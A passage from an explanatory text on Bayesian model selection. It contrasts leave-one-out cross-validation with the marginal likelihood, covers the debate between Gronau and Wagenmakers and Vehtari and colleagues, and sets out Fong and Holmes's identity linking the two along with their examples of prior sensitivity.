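Some analysts turn summed LOO scores into model weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The lead of the law that all ravens are black is limited to 1 nat, so its weight cannot exceed 0.731, however many black ravens are observed. More observations add test cases, but they also bring the rival's predictions closer to the law's, and the two effects balance. If the rival's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, the law's lead falls from 0.69 nats after one observation towards 0.50, so confirming observations reduce its support. The limit is again 1 nat when the law says a coin is fair and exactly half the tosses are heads, or when it says a normal mean is zero and the sample mean is exactly zero. The normal case follows from the formula for A's lead with $Z=0$ and $n_t$ close to $n$.

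Gronau and Wagenmakers attribute the problem to the training data. Both models are fitted to all observations but one before the test, and the flexible model benefits more from them. They suggest penalizing flexible models for the information they gain before the test.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*. They accept the mathematics but consider the property unimportant. They argue that no candidate is exactly true in a real analysis, and that cross-validation is meant for that situation. When a larger model contains a smaller one that fits, the two end up making the same predictions, so it hardly matters which the analyst uses. After 1,000 black ravens, the flexible model gives a probability of 0.999 that the next one is black, and its posterior distribution shows that the law is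 nearly or exactly right. Vehtari and colleagues would usually keep the larger model, provided it passes checks, because its forecasts include more of the uncertainty.

They also object that the weights ignore the uncertainty in LOO scores. They recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that maximise the LOO score of the models' weighted average forecast. In the raven example, stacking gives the law a weight of 1 at any sample size.

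Gronau and Wagenmakers, in their *Rejoinder* (2019), thought that result was no better, because two white swans would then establish that all swans are white. They also gave an example in which stacking forecasts well but its weights don't indicate which model is plausible. Suppose 10 of 20 trials succeed, and three models place the success probability in the ranges 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the middle model a probability of 0.99, while stacking gives it a weight of 0 and each of the others 0.5. An equal mixture of the two extreme models gives each left-out outcome a probability of 0.498. The middle model gives it only 0.479, because leaving out a success tilts the remaining data towards failure, and vice versa.

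They also reject the claim that model probabilities make sense only if one of the models is true. They argue that Bayes' rule only compares the models being considered, just as a posterior distribution compares parameter values within a model that is itself an approximation. So an analyst who accepts one comparison has no principled reason to reject the other.

The rejoinder also answers two more commentaries on the form of the hypotheses. Danielle Navarro pointed out that, under the marginal likelihood, a single exception among any number of observations would rule out the law completely, in favour of a model that may be further from the truth. Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that one black swan does refute "all swans are white", and that someone who disagrees really believes "almost all". The log score behaves the same way, since the law gave that observation zero probability. Richard Shiffrin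 and Suyog Chandramouli proposed comparing models that don't overlap, such as a narrow interval around zero against everything outside it. LOO is then consistent, because the wrong model's predictions can no longer converge to those of the right one.

Most of the dispute depends on whether the analyst wants to make forecasts or test a theory. For forecasting, Vehtari and colleagues have the stronger case, because a bounded lead is the right result when the difference between the models' predictions is shrinking to zero. If the question is whether an effect is exactly zero, Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that a LOO score can never strongly support zero. Vehtari and colleagues concede that cross-validation is also poor at detecting small differences and gets worse with many similar models. They describe this as the drawback of not trusting any model to describe future data.

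Neither method can reliably distinguish a true law from one that is only nearly true. If 99.9% of ravens are black, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing only black ravens. The marginal likelihood would then favour the false law that all ravens are black by 101 to 1.

### Marginal likelihood as cross-validation

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence for one model over another. It looks like a different kind of quantity from a held-out score, but Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that it is a sum of held-out scores. Let $S(p)$ be the mean log predictive density when $p$ observations are held out, averaged over every possible choice of the $p$. Then for a data set of $n$ observations whose order carries no information,

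$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p)$$

The proof starts from the chain rule, which splits the log marginal likelihood into one-step-ahead scores.

1. The total is the same for every ordering of the data, so it also equals the average over all orderings.
2. In a random ordering, the observation in position $t+1$ gets its score from a model trained on a random set of $t$ others.
3. The average of that score over all orderings is therefore the mean score with $n-t$ observations held out, or $S(n-t)$.
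4. Adding up the positions covers every $p$ from 1 to $n$ once.

If we treat model C's distribution for the mean as a prior and the whole data set is the pair (2, 2), the mean score is −2.11 with both observations held out and −1.27 with one held out. These two scores add up to −3.38, which is the log marginal likelihood.

LOO is the term $S(1)$, and a 90/10 comparison estimates the term with a tenth of the data held out. The marginal likelihood gives equal weight to every training size, from no observations to all but one. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes it as cross-validation with the number of held-out observations drawn uniformly at random. Each term in the identity scores an observation the model hasn't seen, so Deshpande and colleagues are too harsh when they criticise the marginal likelihood for measuring only how well a model fits the training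 data. Their conclusion still stands, because many of those terms come from models trained on far less data than the one the analyst will use.

### How much the prior matters

The first prediction in that sum uses no data, so it depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms come from models trained, on average, on less than 5% of the data. They show the effect with 100 observations simulated from a straight line with slope 0.5 and noise variance 1. They compare a constant, a line and a quadratic curve, using three values for the prior variance of the coefficients other than the intercept.

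| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

These are log marginal likelihoods. The line, which is the correct model, scores highest under the first two priors, but the constant scores highest under the third. Raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide, which divides its density near the plausible slopes by about 100. This lowers the line's score by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the quadratic's by twice that. Widening the prior further would lower their scores without limit.

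The 100 observations outweigh either prior, so the posterior and the held-out scores hardly change. Fong and Holmes held out 10% of the data and scored the test observations cumulatively. Scaled to 100 observations, the line's score was −149.34 with a prior variance of 1 and −149.35 with a prior variance of 10,000.

In the earlier comparison of models A and B with 1,000 observations, the marginal likelihood is higher for B when $Z^2$ exceeds 6.9 if the prior on B's mean has variance 1, or 16.1 if it has variance 10,000. Cross-validation has the same thresholds when it trains on about 17% and 7% of the data, respectively, so a vague prior acts much like a small training set. Unlike LOO's threshold, both marginal likelihood thresholds keep rising as the data set grows, so the marginal likelihood is consistent in this example.

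Gronau and Wagenmakers defend the dependence on the prior. In psychology, they argue, parameters stand for quantities that theories describe, so the prior is part of the theory under test. They recommend repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors, because it is informative if the conclusion changes. Their argument is persuasive when a theory specifies the prior. But Gustafsson and Villani point out that complex hierarchical models have many parameters for which nobody can specify a detailed prior, and a poorly chosen part of the prior could then decide the comparison. LOO can also depend on the prior. In the raven example, as the sample grows, the law's lead approaches a limit that depends on the rival's prior.

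Fong and Holmes give another argument for the marginal likelihood. They consider scores that are added up as observations arrive, and among these only the log posterior predictive density gives the same total for every ordering and grouping of the data. An average of separate held-out scores lacks this property because it changes with the share of the data used for training.

Vehtari and colleagues note that when no model is true, the marginal likelihood still ends up favouring the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, but their case for using it is weaker in that situation. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a paper on models for reconstructing evolutionary trees, concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best approximation and that LOO is the best of the cross-validation methods.

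Fong and Holmes propose a compromise that drops the terms with the least training data by reserving part of the data, such as 10% or 50%, for preparatory training and adding up only the later terms. The result equals the log joint density of the held-out part, averaged over random splits. With half of the data reserved, the line scored highest under all three priors, between −149.55 and −149.68, while the constant scored −153.21. The quadratic was at most 0.4 nats behind the line, so the compromise removed the vague prior's penalty but also most of the evidence against the quadratic's unnecessary parameter.
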